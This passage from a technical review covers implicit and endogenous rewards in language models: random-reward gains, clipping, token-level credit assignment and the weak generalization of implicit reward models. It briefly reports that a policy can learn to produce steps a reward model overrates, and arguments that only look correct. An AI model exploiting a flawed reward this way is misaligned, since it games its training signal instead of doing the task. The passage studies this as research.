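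Much of the gain seems to come from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. It was right 61% of the time with code and 35% of the time without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code above 90%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which either wrote no code or wrote it badly, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

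Training on random rewards can make a language model more accurate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of unreliable reward signals, describe an analysis that instead predicts the model will drift aimlessly when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They show that clipping tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often. When they switched it off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts more weight on the starting model and the prompt, which determine what useful behaviour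 random updates can bring out.

If clipping is the explanation, training on random rewards makes likely responses more likely, which is roughly what the endogenous reward is designed to do. Li and colleagues did not run a random-reward control, so their gain of 5.8 points is not evidence that the endogenous reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The two kinds of training may still work differently. In the example Li and colleagues print, the original model writes Python code and makes up the code's output, while the retrained model solves the problem without code.

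The starting scores are another source of doubt. Li and colleagues report 63.0 on MATH-500 for the starting model and Shao and colleagues report 49.4, so differences in testing conditions can change the score by about three times the 4.4 points that the endogenous reward added. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the random-reward gains and found that Qwen's official chat template, which Li and colleagues used, substantially lowers the base models' scores. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model learning the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the starting model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when tested properly.

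### A reward from supervised fine-tuning

The assumption about expert writers is easier to accept for supervised fine-tuning, where developers choose the demonstrations. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derived the same equivalence with IQ-Learn for this stage. They also proved that the error in the recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But the proof requires the kind of penalty on rewards that makes the solution unique, and the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without one, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reward they recover from a fine-tuned model.

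They fine-tuned four pretrained models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each one further by reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reward was a response's log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. This is a log ratio like those in preference training, so it is not strictly an endogenous reward. The subtraction removes most of the reward a response would otherwise get for traits unrelated to the demonstrations, such as being short.

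With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models beat the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three benchmarks. The more telling result is what happened with other rewards:

| Reward | Win rate against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Log-probability minus that of the halfway copy | 55–67% |
| Log-probability plus the change in soft value | 52–64% |
| Log-probability alone | 40–51% |

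Training on the log-probability alone made the models worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, which Li, Vu and colleagues blame on its bias towards short responses. Since the algorithm was the same each time, reinforcement learning by itself cannot explain the gains. Three of the four models are also outside the Qwen family, which makes the random-reward explanation less likely.

The reward in the middle row is the endogenous reward as the paper defines it. It did better than the log-probability, although in theory the two differ only by shaping and have the same optimal policy. Rewards with the same optimal policy can still produce different models after a short run, because training stops far from the optimum. The soft values may have made the updates less noisy, since subtracting a suitable baseline from the return is a common way to steady this kind of training.

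The paper also varied the discount factor from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results with no discounting, which is the setting where the equivalence holds. *Generalist Reward Models* used discounts of 0.93 and 0.95. The two papers used different rewards and tasks, so this doesn't show that those discounts were a mistake. But discounting is less necessary with the log ratio, because the log ratio doesn't penalise length in the same way.

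### Adding a check on correctness

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the endogenous reward and begin to address one of its weaknesses. They accept that logits are soft Q-values but object that the resulting reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it is logically sound, a problem they call "mimetic bias". A model trained on such a reward can learn to produce arguments that only look correct.

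Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those whose final answer passes a check, and uses them to build a target for the model's logits. The reward for each step is the endogenous reward plus a term that depends on how far the model is from this target. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on difficult problems from the MATH dataset was 46.2% for the original model, 53.9% after training on the endogenous reward and 65.2% with the new method.

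The middle figure somewhat supports Li and colleagues, because it comes from another group and a model ten times larger. But that model is also a Qwen model, and again there was no random-reward control. The further gain of 11 points can't be attributed to the logits alone, because the method learns from solutions that passed a check.

The added reward term is a form of potential-based shaping, which by itself should not change which policy is best. It can speed up learning, and removing it lowered performance by 6.8 points. But the method also trains the model directly to match the logits built from the checked solutions, which can add information about correctness from outside the model.

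## Do the token-level rewards mark the tokens that matter?

There is good evidence that rewards computed from log ratios help training, but much weaker evidence that they correctly mark the tokens responsible for a good or bad outcome, which is called credit assignment. Rewards can help training even when their credit assignment is poor.

### What correct credit would look like

Since a log ratio is a kind of advantage, it should be large where a token changes the expected outcome, which isn't always where a reader would notice a mistake. Suppose a model nearly always uses a formula for a counting problem, and gets the right answer 90% of the time when it does. This time it starts listing the cases by hand, which works 30% of the time. Several lines later it leaves out a case and gets the wrong answer. In ordinary Q-values, the decision to list the cases lowered the expected reward by 0.6,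 and the omission lowered it by 0.3. A correct token-level reward would therefore give the larger penalty to the decision to list the cases, even though that sentence contains no error.

Conversely, an obvious mistake should have a log ratio near zero if the model usually notices and corrects it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a wrong step can even help by ruling out an approach that doesn't work.

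### The altered summary

The best-known example comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who used a Pythia model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. In one post, the writer had told an interviewer they would ask for a salary of 38k to 45k, and was then offered 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, and calculated the log ratio of every token in both versions.

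If comparisons between whole summaries had taught the model to assign credit, the false tokens should have low rewards. Rafailov and colleagues report that both changes did get low rewards, while the other tokens kept roughly the rewards they had before. The words between the two changes kept reasonable rewards, so the first error did not lower the rewards of everything after it.

Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a qualitative illustration, and we cannot judge from a few coloured summaries how often the method fails. The example is also an easy case, because the false salary is both where a reader sees the error and where the summary gets worse. We therefore cannot tell which of the two the rewards track.

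### Step rewards from final answers

Most quantitative work on this question uses mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a solution divides naturally into steps. An explicit model that scores each step is called a process reward model. Training one normally requires a label for every step, which is expensive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that labels for the final answers are enough if the reward is a log ratio.

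They train a model so that correct solutions get higher implicit rewards than wrong ones. To score an unfinished solution, they add up the log ratios of the tokens so far:

$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)}$$

The reward of a step is the change in $q$ from the start of the step to its end.

To see why $q_t$ is a Q-value, imagine letting the reference model finish the solution in every possible way. Let $R$ be the reward of the finished solution, so that $\exp(R/\beta)$ is its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Averaging this ratio over the possible continuations $z$ gives

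$$\sum_z \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)\,\pi(z \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)}$$

The reference model's probabilities for the continuation cancel, and the trained model's add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ then gives

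$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(R/\beta)\big]$$

This is the soft Q-value with the reference term outside, for a reward given only at the end. In the two-token example, the log ratios of AA and AB are 0.760 and −1.240. The average of their exponentials is 1.214, and its logarithm is 0.194, the log ratio of the first A.

$q_t$ is an exponential average of the final reward, which gives extra weight to the best continuations, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. They prove that it lies between the plain average and the maximum, and that a small $\beta$ brings it close to the maximum. They set $\beta$ to 0.05. Suppose a correct solution has a reward 1 higher than a wrong one, and a bad step cuts the reference model's chance of success from 90% to 1%. The plain average falls by 0.89, but $q_t$ falls by only 0.22. If the step made success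 impossible, $q_t$ would fall by almost 1. At this setting, the rewards mostly measure whether a correct answer is still possible, and only weakly how likely it is.

The derivation also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that a model's scores for unfinished solutions are consistent with its scores for finished ones. Whether those scores are related to correctness depends on training, including how well the model scores continuations that were not in its training data.

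### Choosing between solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 maths problems with eight sampled solutions each. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion then each generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions to every test problem. The trained model scored every step of these solutions, and each solution's score was its lowest step score. The solution with the highest score became the final answer.

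Averaged over the nine combinations, this gave the right answer 50.4% of the time with a scoring model trained with DPO, compared with 39.1% for a single solution from each generator. A process reward model built by the Math-Shepherd method, which labels each step by sampling several continuations and checking how they end, reached 47.8% and needed at least 40 times as much computation as the DPO version. The advantage over Math-Shepherd depends on the loss, because the weakest of the four losses tested reached only 45.7%.

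These results show that the step rewards are useful for ranking solutions. They are poor evidence that the rewards identify the right steps, because a scorer can choose the right solution even if it penalizes correct steps in the incorrect ones. In one of the paper's checks, the researchers dropped the reference model and scored steps by the DPO model's log-probabilities alone, and accuracy was no lower. Dropping the reference model changes the reward of every step, so this test is not sensitive to the individual rewards.

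The starting Llama model, with no further training, reached 45.8% when its log-probabilities were used to score the steps. Much of the ability to rank solutions therefore existed before the training on outcomes.

The DPO version of the trained scorer solved 25.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 45.2% for the model it started from. This is puzzling because the scorer is in theory the soft-optimal policy for its own reward, so a reward that favours correct solutions should make it better at solving problems. One possible explanation is that it gives too high a reward to some text that never appeared in its training data, and then generates that text when solving problems.

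### Token rewards in preference training

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) introduces reinforced token optimization (RTO), which trains one model with DPO and then a second with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. During PPO, each token receives a reward proportional to its log ratio under the DPO model. The usual KL penalty applies throughout, and a small explicit reward model adds a score at the end of the response.

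The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. Suppose there are two tokens in the vocabulary, every response is three tokens long, and the best response has a probability of at least one half under an ideal policy. A learner that is given only a score for each finished response may have to try all eight responses. A learner that is given the ideal policy's log-probability for each token can discard whole branches and needs at most four. But this argument assumes the token rewards are correct, so it shows why good credit assignment would be valuable without showing that DPO provides it.

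The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Zhong and colleagues moved the same rewards to different places to find out where the gain came from. The scores below are win rates, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Rewards used with PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model only, at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO: a reward for each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
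| RTO's rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, all paid at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Token rewards, with their total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The last row is the most informative. Subtracting the total of the token rewards leaves each response with exactly the explicit reward model's score, so the token rewards act only as shaping and should not change the best policy. The model still did about as well as under RTO and far better than with the explicit score alone, so most of the gain came from the timing of the rewards rather than better judgement of whole responses.

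Rewards that arrive sooner can help training even if they credit the wrong tokens. PPO relies on a second network to estimate future rewards, and earlier rewards make it less dependent on those estimates, which are often poor early in training. The drop in performance from token to sentence rewards suggests that fine placement helps, but sentence rewards also arrive later. A useful control would shuffle the token rewards within each response, keeping their total the same. If training improved just as much, accurate credit could not be the reason.

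The similarly named *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a term to the DPO loss that measures, at each position, how far the model has moved from the reference model. The term is meant to limit this drift, especially on rejected responses, and to keep the model's output varied. Its value at each position depends on the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, not on which one the response contains, so it does not give a particular token credit or blame.

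Results from other groups are mixed. Zhong and colleagues measured 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2 for token-level DPO and 17.4% for ordinary DPO. In *2D-DPO*, Li and colleagues found token-level DPO worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, at 25.9% against 29.4% for a Qwen model and 23.4% against 25.9% for a Llama model.

### PRIME

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, uses log ratios in reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems. It trains a policy and a separate reward model together. The policy generates four solutions to each problem, and a program checks them. PRIME uses the results to update the reward model, whose log ratios supply a reward for each token. The policy then learns from these token rewards and the program's results. Both models start as copies of the reference model, so every token reward is zero at first.

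After 240 steps of training with PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a model trained only on the program's verdicts. PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it took about half the time overall. Because both runs used the same starting model and the same verdicts, the difference between them is better evidence than a gain over an untrained Qwen model, which random rewards can also produce.

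It is tempting to credit the token-level detail for this. One of the paper's comparisons points the other way. In a simplified setting without discounting, Cui and colleagues tried two ways of using the log ratios. Let $R_o$ be the program's verdict, $R_\phi$ the reward model's score for the whole response, and $q_{t-1}$ the sum of the log ratios, times $\beta$, before token $t$. The signal that the policy receives for token $t$ is

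$$A_t^{\text{value}} = R_o - q_{t-1}, \qquad A_t^{\text{reward}} = R_o + R_\phi - q_{t-1}$$

The left version uses the log ratios to estimate the value of the state. The right version adds up the token rewards from $t$ to the end, which equals the whole score minus the part already received. The right version did much better, and Cui and colleagues conclude that log ratios work better as rewards than as values.

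But the two signals differ only by $R_\phi$, which is the same for every token in a response, so the differences between tokens are identical in both. One version must therefore outperform the other because of the extra score for the whole response, which can distinguish between two solutions that the program marks the same. More generally, when a policy gradient method adds up undiscounted rewards in this way, how a fixed total is divided among tokens affects the noise in the updates but not their average, because a token cannot influence rewards that came before it. A reward model could give low rewards to the wrong tokens and still move the policy in the right direction on average.

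Wrong token rewards can also do harm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that adding up imperfect step rewards compounds their errors, so a model can learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates. The PURE method limits this by using only the lowest step reward in a solution. Cui and colleagues instead keep updating the reward model. When they left it fixed, it became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy changed, whereas the updated versions improved. This test covered whole solutions, so a reward model could pass it without locating any errors.

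### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests whether a model can locate errors. It consists of maths solutions in which people have marked the earliest wrong step, if there is one. A model has to find that step or report that the solution is correct. For a method that gives each step a number, the researchers choose a threshold and treat the first step that scores below it as the error. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model that never reports an error scores zero.

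Looking only for the first error avoids having to judge the steps after it. A later step may be a valid deduction from a false result, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that it can then be ambiguous whether the step is correct.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compares log-ratio rewards with several alternatives on this benchmark. GSM8K contains school word problems, and the last two sets contain competition-level problems.

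| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratios, trained with DPO (8B) | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Log ratios, trained with cross-entropy (8B) | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| Nikulkov's method (8B) | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Reward divided by attention weights (8B) | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| Model trained on step labels (72B) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

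Log ratios clearly help locate errors, at least in easy problems. They do much better than attention weights, which measure how strongly the final token draws on each earlier one. But on competition problems, log ratios do far worse than the model trained on step labels. That model is nine times larger, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

The weakness also doesn't seem limited to log ratios. Nikulkov's method trains an explicit reward model so that its score at every token predicts its score for the finished response. This model learned from the same reasoning data as the log-ratio models, with labels only for final answers, and scored just 1.7 points higher than the best of them. Those labels may contain too little information about which step went wrong.

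The log ratios could be good advantages even if they score low on this benchmark. In the counting problem, the first wrong step is the missing case, but most of the expected loss comes from the earlier decision to list cases by hand. A perfect advantage could be lowest at that decision, and the benchmark would count this as a failure to locate the error.

Nikulkov also tested whether a score for the first half of a response predicts which of two responses people or AI judges preferred. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary reward model was right 51% of the time, close to chance, because its training had used only the score at the final token. Log ratios were right 80% of the time and Nikulkov's method 85%. The sum of log ratios can therefore help predict which response is preferred well before the end. Larger models improved the accuracy of log ratios only slightly, from 74%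 with the smallest Qwen model to 78% with the largest, while the accuracy of Nikulkov's method rose from 64% to 89%. The test is coarse, since a response that is better throughout will usually have a better first half, and a method can recognise that without identifying which tokens made the difference.

A more direct way to test the advantage reading would be to sample many continuations before and after each step and compare the change in their rewards with the step's log ratio. Math-Shepherd's labels come from this kind of sampling. When Yuan and colleagues trained their log-ratio model further on those labels, its average accuracy at choosing solutions stayed at about 50%. The log ratios may already have contained the same information, or, as Yuan and colleagues warn, the labels may have been too noisy to help. The more direct test would also have to use the exponential average of the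 rewards, because with $\beta$ at 0.05, even perfect log ratios would not match changes in the plain success rate.

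## How well do implicit rewards judge unfamiliar responses?

An auditor will often want to apply a recovered reward to text unlike anything in the training data. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well implicit rewards would judge such text compared with explicit reward models. Later experiments show that implicit rewards are usually worse at judging unfamiliar wording, although they sometimes do better on unfamiliar subjects.

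### One model, two ways to score

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss, differing only in how they compute the score. As a network processes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it produces a list of numbers at each token, called a hidden representation. The explicit model's score is $u \cdot h_{x,y}$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation at the end of the response and $u$ is a list of learned weights. The implicit model's score is $\beta$ times the log ratio.

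In principle, a log ratio can express any reward that comparisons could reveal, so how well each model judges unfamiliar responses depends on what it learns from limited data. Researchers usually measure this by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

### The gap as first found

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence by testing more than 80 public reward models. Among the 20 best open ones, those trained with DPO scored 48% to 56% on test sets from older preference datasets, while explicit models trained as classifiers scored 71% to 75%. But these models had different starting points and training data, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from how they compute rewards.

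Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, practically a tie. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The gap was modest, averaging 3 percentage points with a maximum of 7. The gap appeared both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when a different model wrote the responses.

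Even a gap of this size can affect training. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more recent benchmark, also found an explicit reward model more accurate than a DPO model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each prompt comes with four responses that differ in style, for example in formality or technical detail, and calls for one of those styles. The explicit model chose correctly between two responses 62.7% of the time, against 55.4% for the DPO model. It picked the best of four 39.3% of the time, against 31.1% for the DPO model.

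The main early exception is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), where DPO models did better than their explicit counterparts. Some of its response pairs differ very little. In one, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat are identical except that the correct one uses "superposition" and the wrong one uses "entanglement". An explicit reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47.

### What one comparison teaches each model

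Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to what each training step changes. For example, suppose a prompt has a one-word answer and people preferred "yes" to "no". Suppose also that training keeps the hidden representations fixed and adjusts only the layer that turns them into a score or logits.

For the implicit model, training on this comparison raises the logit of "yes" and lowers the logit of "no" by the same amount. It leaves the logits of all other words unchanged. If the change is 1.39 in each direction and $\beta$ is 1, the result might look like this:

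| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| certainly | 0.40 | 0.19 | −0.75 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.14 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.75 |

"Certainly" means much the same as "yes", but its reward has fallen because the probabilities must add up to one. Its reward also equals that of "never". The model has learned the comparison it was trained on, but not whether "certainly" or "never" is better. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for one-token responses and fixed representations. If neither of two answers to a prompt appeared as a response in training, the implicit model gives them equal rewards however long training lasts, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%.

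The explicit model learns something more general. Its weights move in the direction of the difference between the two representations, so the reward of any other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

$$h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. "Certainly" therefore gains reward if its representation is more closely aligned with that of "yes" than with that of "no". Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so the lesson can carry over to words that training never used.

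For longer responses, the change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity between the representations of the text before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

Here $a$ is the token in the new response and $p$ gives the model's next-token probabilities at that point, while $b$ and $q$ are the corresponding token and probabilities for the training response. The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Suppose people preferred the training response and the preceding texts have similar representations. If the tokens match, the coefficient is positive and the new response gains reward. If they differ, the coefficient tends to be negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms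 often would be. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase. The effect reverses for a rejected training response, so a paraphrase of a bad answer can gain reward.

Real training also changes the representations, which adds terms that are much harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters in their experiments.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

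Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then switched to paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

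A score of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models consistently preferred disagreement. The choice of phrases may have made the result more extreme. Two of the four rejected responses in training began with "My", as did both paraphrases that expressed agreement, so a model that had learned to penalise that opening would rank the paraphrased pairs backwards. Such a model would still be relying on wording, but we shouldn't expect paraphrasing to reverse implicit rewards in general.

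The main experiment used more realistic text. Razin and colleagues trained six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. They tested the models on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, on GPT-4.1's paraphrases and translations of those same responses, and on maths and code. Three runs per model gave 18 comparisons on each test set. In the table, accuracies within one point of each other count as ties.

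| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22% | 0% | 78% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
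| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 28% | 72% |

Explicit reward models were clearly better on chat, including reworded chat. Each test set had only 200 pairs, so the 3-point gap in French could be due to chance, but the gaps of more than 10 points are too large to be.

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording, but the table supports this only indirectly. Paraphrasing lowered scores by almost the same amount for both types of model, 6.5 points for explicit and 6.7 for implicit, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores more than the implicit models'. The implicit models were already 10.6 points behind on ordinary held-out chat. Razin and colleagues argue that even these responses express familiar kinds of content in new words, so they also test whether a model can generalize across wordings. That is reasonable, but Lin and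 colleagues found no such gap on held-out pairs. A training set of 2,000 comparisons contains relatively few wordings, which may have disadvantaged the implicit models in particular.

Training on maths produced a much larger gap on unfamiliar responses. After training on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, barely better than guessing. This fits the wording explanation well, because the subject stayed the same while the style of the solutions changed. However, it doesn't show that the explicit models could check mathematics. Each RewardBench pair contains a reference answer and a wrong solution written by a language model, so a scorer could do well by recognising which one the language model wrote.

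The implicit models' success on code is harder to explain, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work. The implicit models also scored higher on code after training on maths, by 74.0% to 60.4%. Each code pair contains a correct program and a buggy one, and the bug can be just a few tokens. Sensitivity to individual tokens might help there, as it might with "superposition" and "entanglement". If so, the same sensitivity would make implicit rewards less reliable when a change is harmless and more reliable when it is small but important, though nobody has tested this directly.

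Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap on chat, using only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found support for neither. One was that an implicit reward depends on the representations at every token, including ones partway through the response that may be misleading. But explicit models that averaged the representations of all the tokens behaved like ordinary explicit models. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward also left the pattern unchanged, which counts against the second explanation, that the reference model caused the gap.

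They also trained generative verifiers, which score a response by the probability of the verdict "Yes". On paraphrased chat, these verifiers reached 66.7%, close to the explicit models and well above the implicit ones. The implicit models' weaker results therefore come from scoring a response by its own probability. A language model can avoid this problem and still use a token probability as its score, as the verifiers do.

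### Must an implicit model learn to write what it judges?

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model, because it is also a language model, may have to learn during training to generate responses as well as judge them. Generating is often the harder task. Most people, for example, can check a completed sudoku far more easily than they can complete one.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They set out to explain why training a reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning usually works better in practice than DPO, even though this two-stage method cannot add any information about human preferences to what was in the original comparisons. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

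An experiment with Pythia models on Reddit summaries reproduced the advantage, using the same data, starting model and training algorithm throughout. An explicit reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the model was then trained with DPO on the best and the worst. The resulting models beat ordinary DPO without any new human judgements. Nearly tripling the number of posts used at this stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples simply make training easier.

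Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on the soft Q-values behind the logits. You can judge a finished route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A Q-function has to contain much more information, because it must rank the possible directions at every point. The log-probabilities that DPO adjusts encode a Q-function, so Swamy and colleagues argue that learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning the whole policy. An explicit reward model can learn a simple rule for judging finished responses, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rules.

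Several of the argument's predictions were correct. Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on held-out summaries. An explicit model much smaller than the language model picked good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that the rule for judging them is fairly simple. The advantage of the two-stage method should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, the extra stage improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. It gave no improvement when the reward was the word overlap with a particular human summary, because a judge that knows that summary could copy it.

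Razin and colleagues dispute that conclusions about the accuracy of implicit rewards follow from this argument. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, so a model can rank responses perfectly while hardly ever producing a good one. Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution once in a billion attempts, and training makes every correct solution about 2.7 times as likely while leaving the relative probabilities of wrong ones almost unchanged. Each correct solution then has a reward about $\beta$ higher than any wrong one, but the model still writes a correct solution fewer than three times in a billion attempts.

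To test whether training can produce a model that judges answers correctly without being able to generate them, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid cycle and one invalid ordering of the points. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward models judged 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward models 98.0%. When the implicit models generated one answer for each network, none was a valid cycle.

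This shows that an implicit model can learn to judge without learning to generate, but not that judging is always as easy for an implicit model as for an explicit one. A Hamiltonian cycle can be checked one link at a time, which suits a score summed over tokens. The quality of a summary may depend on how its parts fit together, so the Q-function argument could be stronger there.

Very short responses are a better test of the two explanations. Swamy and colleagues expect the difficulty to disappear when a response is a single decision, because the reward and the policy are then equally complex. Razin and colleagues prove that implicit rewards fail on unseen wording even in that case. Their experiment used short statements of agreement, which involved almost no planning, and the implicit reward models still failed on the paraphrases. Reliance on particular tokens is therefore the better explanation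 for failures on unfamiliar wording. Razin and colleagues accept that the argument about judging and generating may still help explain why reinforcement learning produces better language models than DPO.

### What a low implicit reward tells an auditor

A response can have a low implicit reward even if training made the model more likely to express the same content. In the one-word example, "certainly" has a reward of −0.75 because the model is now less likely to say that word, but the total probability of agreeing rose from 80% to 94%. An auditor who tested only "certainly" might wrongly conclude that training had discouraged agreement.

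When an answer has only a few possible wordings, the auditor can add up their probabilities before taking the log ratio. With $\beta$ at 1, this correctly ranks agreement (0.16) above disagreement (−1.22). A long answer has too many wordings to list, but the auditor can write several versions of each answer and see how much their rewards vary. If rewards differ more between two versions of the same answer than between the answers being compared, the log ratios are a poor measure of the content.

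Another option is to change only the word that matters, such as swapping "Sydney" for "Canberra" in a sentence about Australia's capital. This removes most of the variation in wording, though the two words may still differ in how often they appeared in the preference data. Implicit rewards may also work best on such pairs, if their strong results on code do come from sensitivity to individual tokens.

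## Do the logits of models trained in practice behave like values?

An auditor can read the training reward from a model's logits only if the model is soft-optimal for that reward, the auditor knows $\beta$ and the reference model, and a single stage of training separates the two models. Common training methods break these conditions, so the auditor may recover the reward at the wrong scale or even find a reward that nobody used. Some researchers have tried to meet the conditions by training the logits to be soft Q-values, and others look for values in the network's hidden layers instead.

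### Stopping early, clipping and weak penalties

Training usually stops long before the policy reaches its optimum. Until it does, the log ratios depend on both the reward and how often the model sampled each response.

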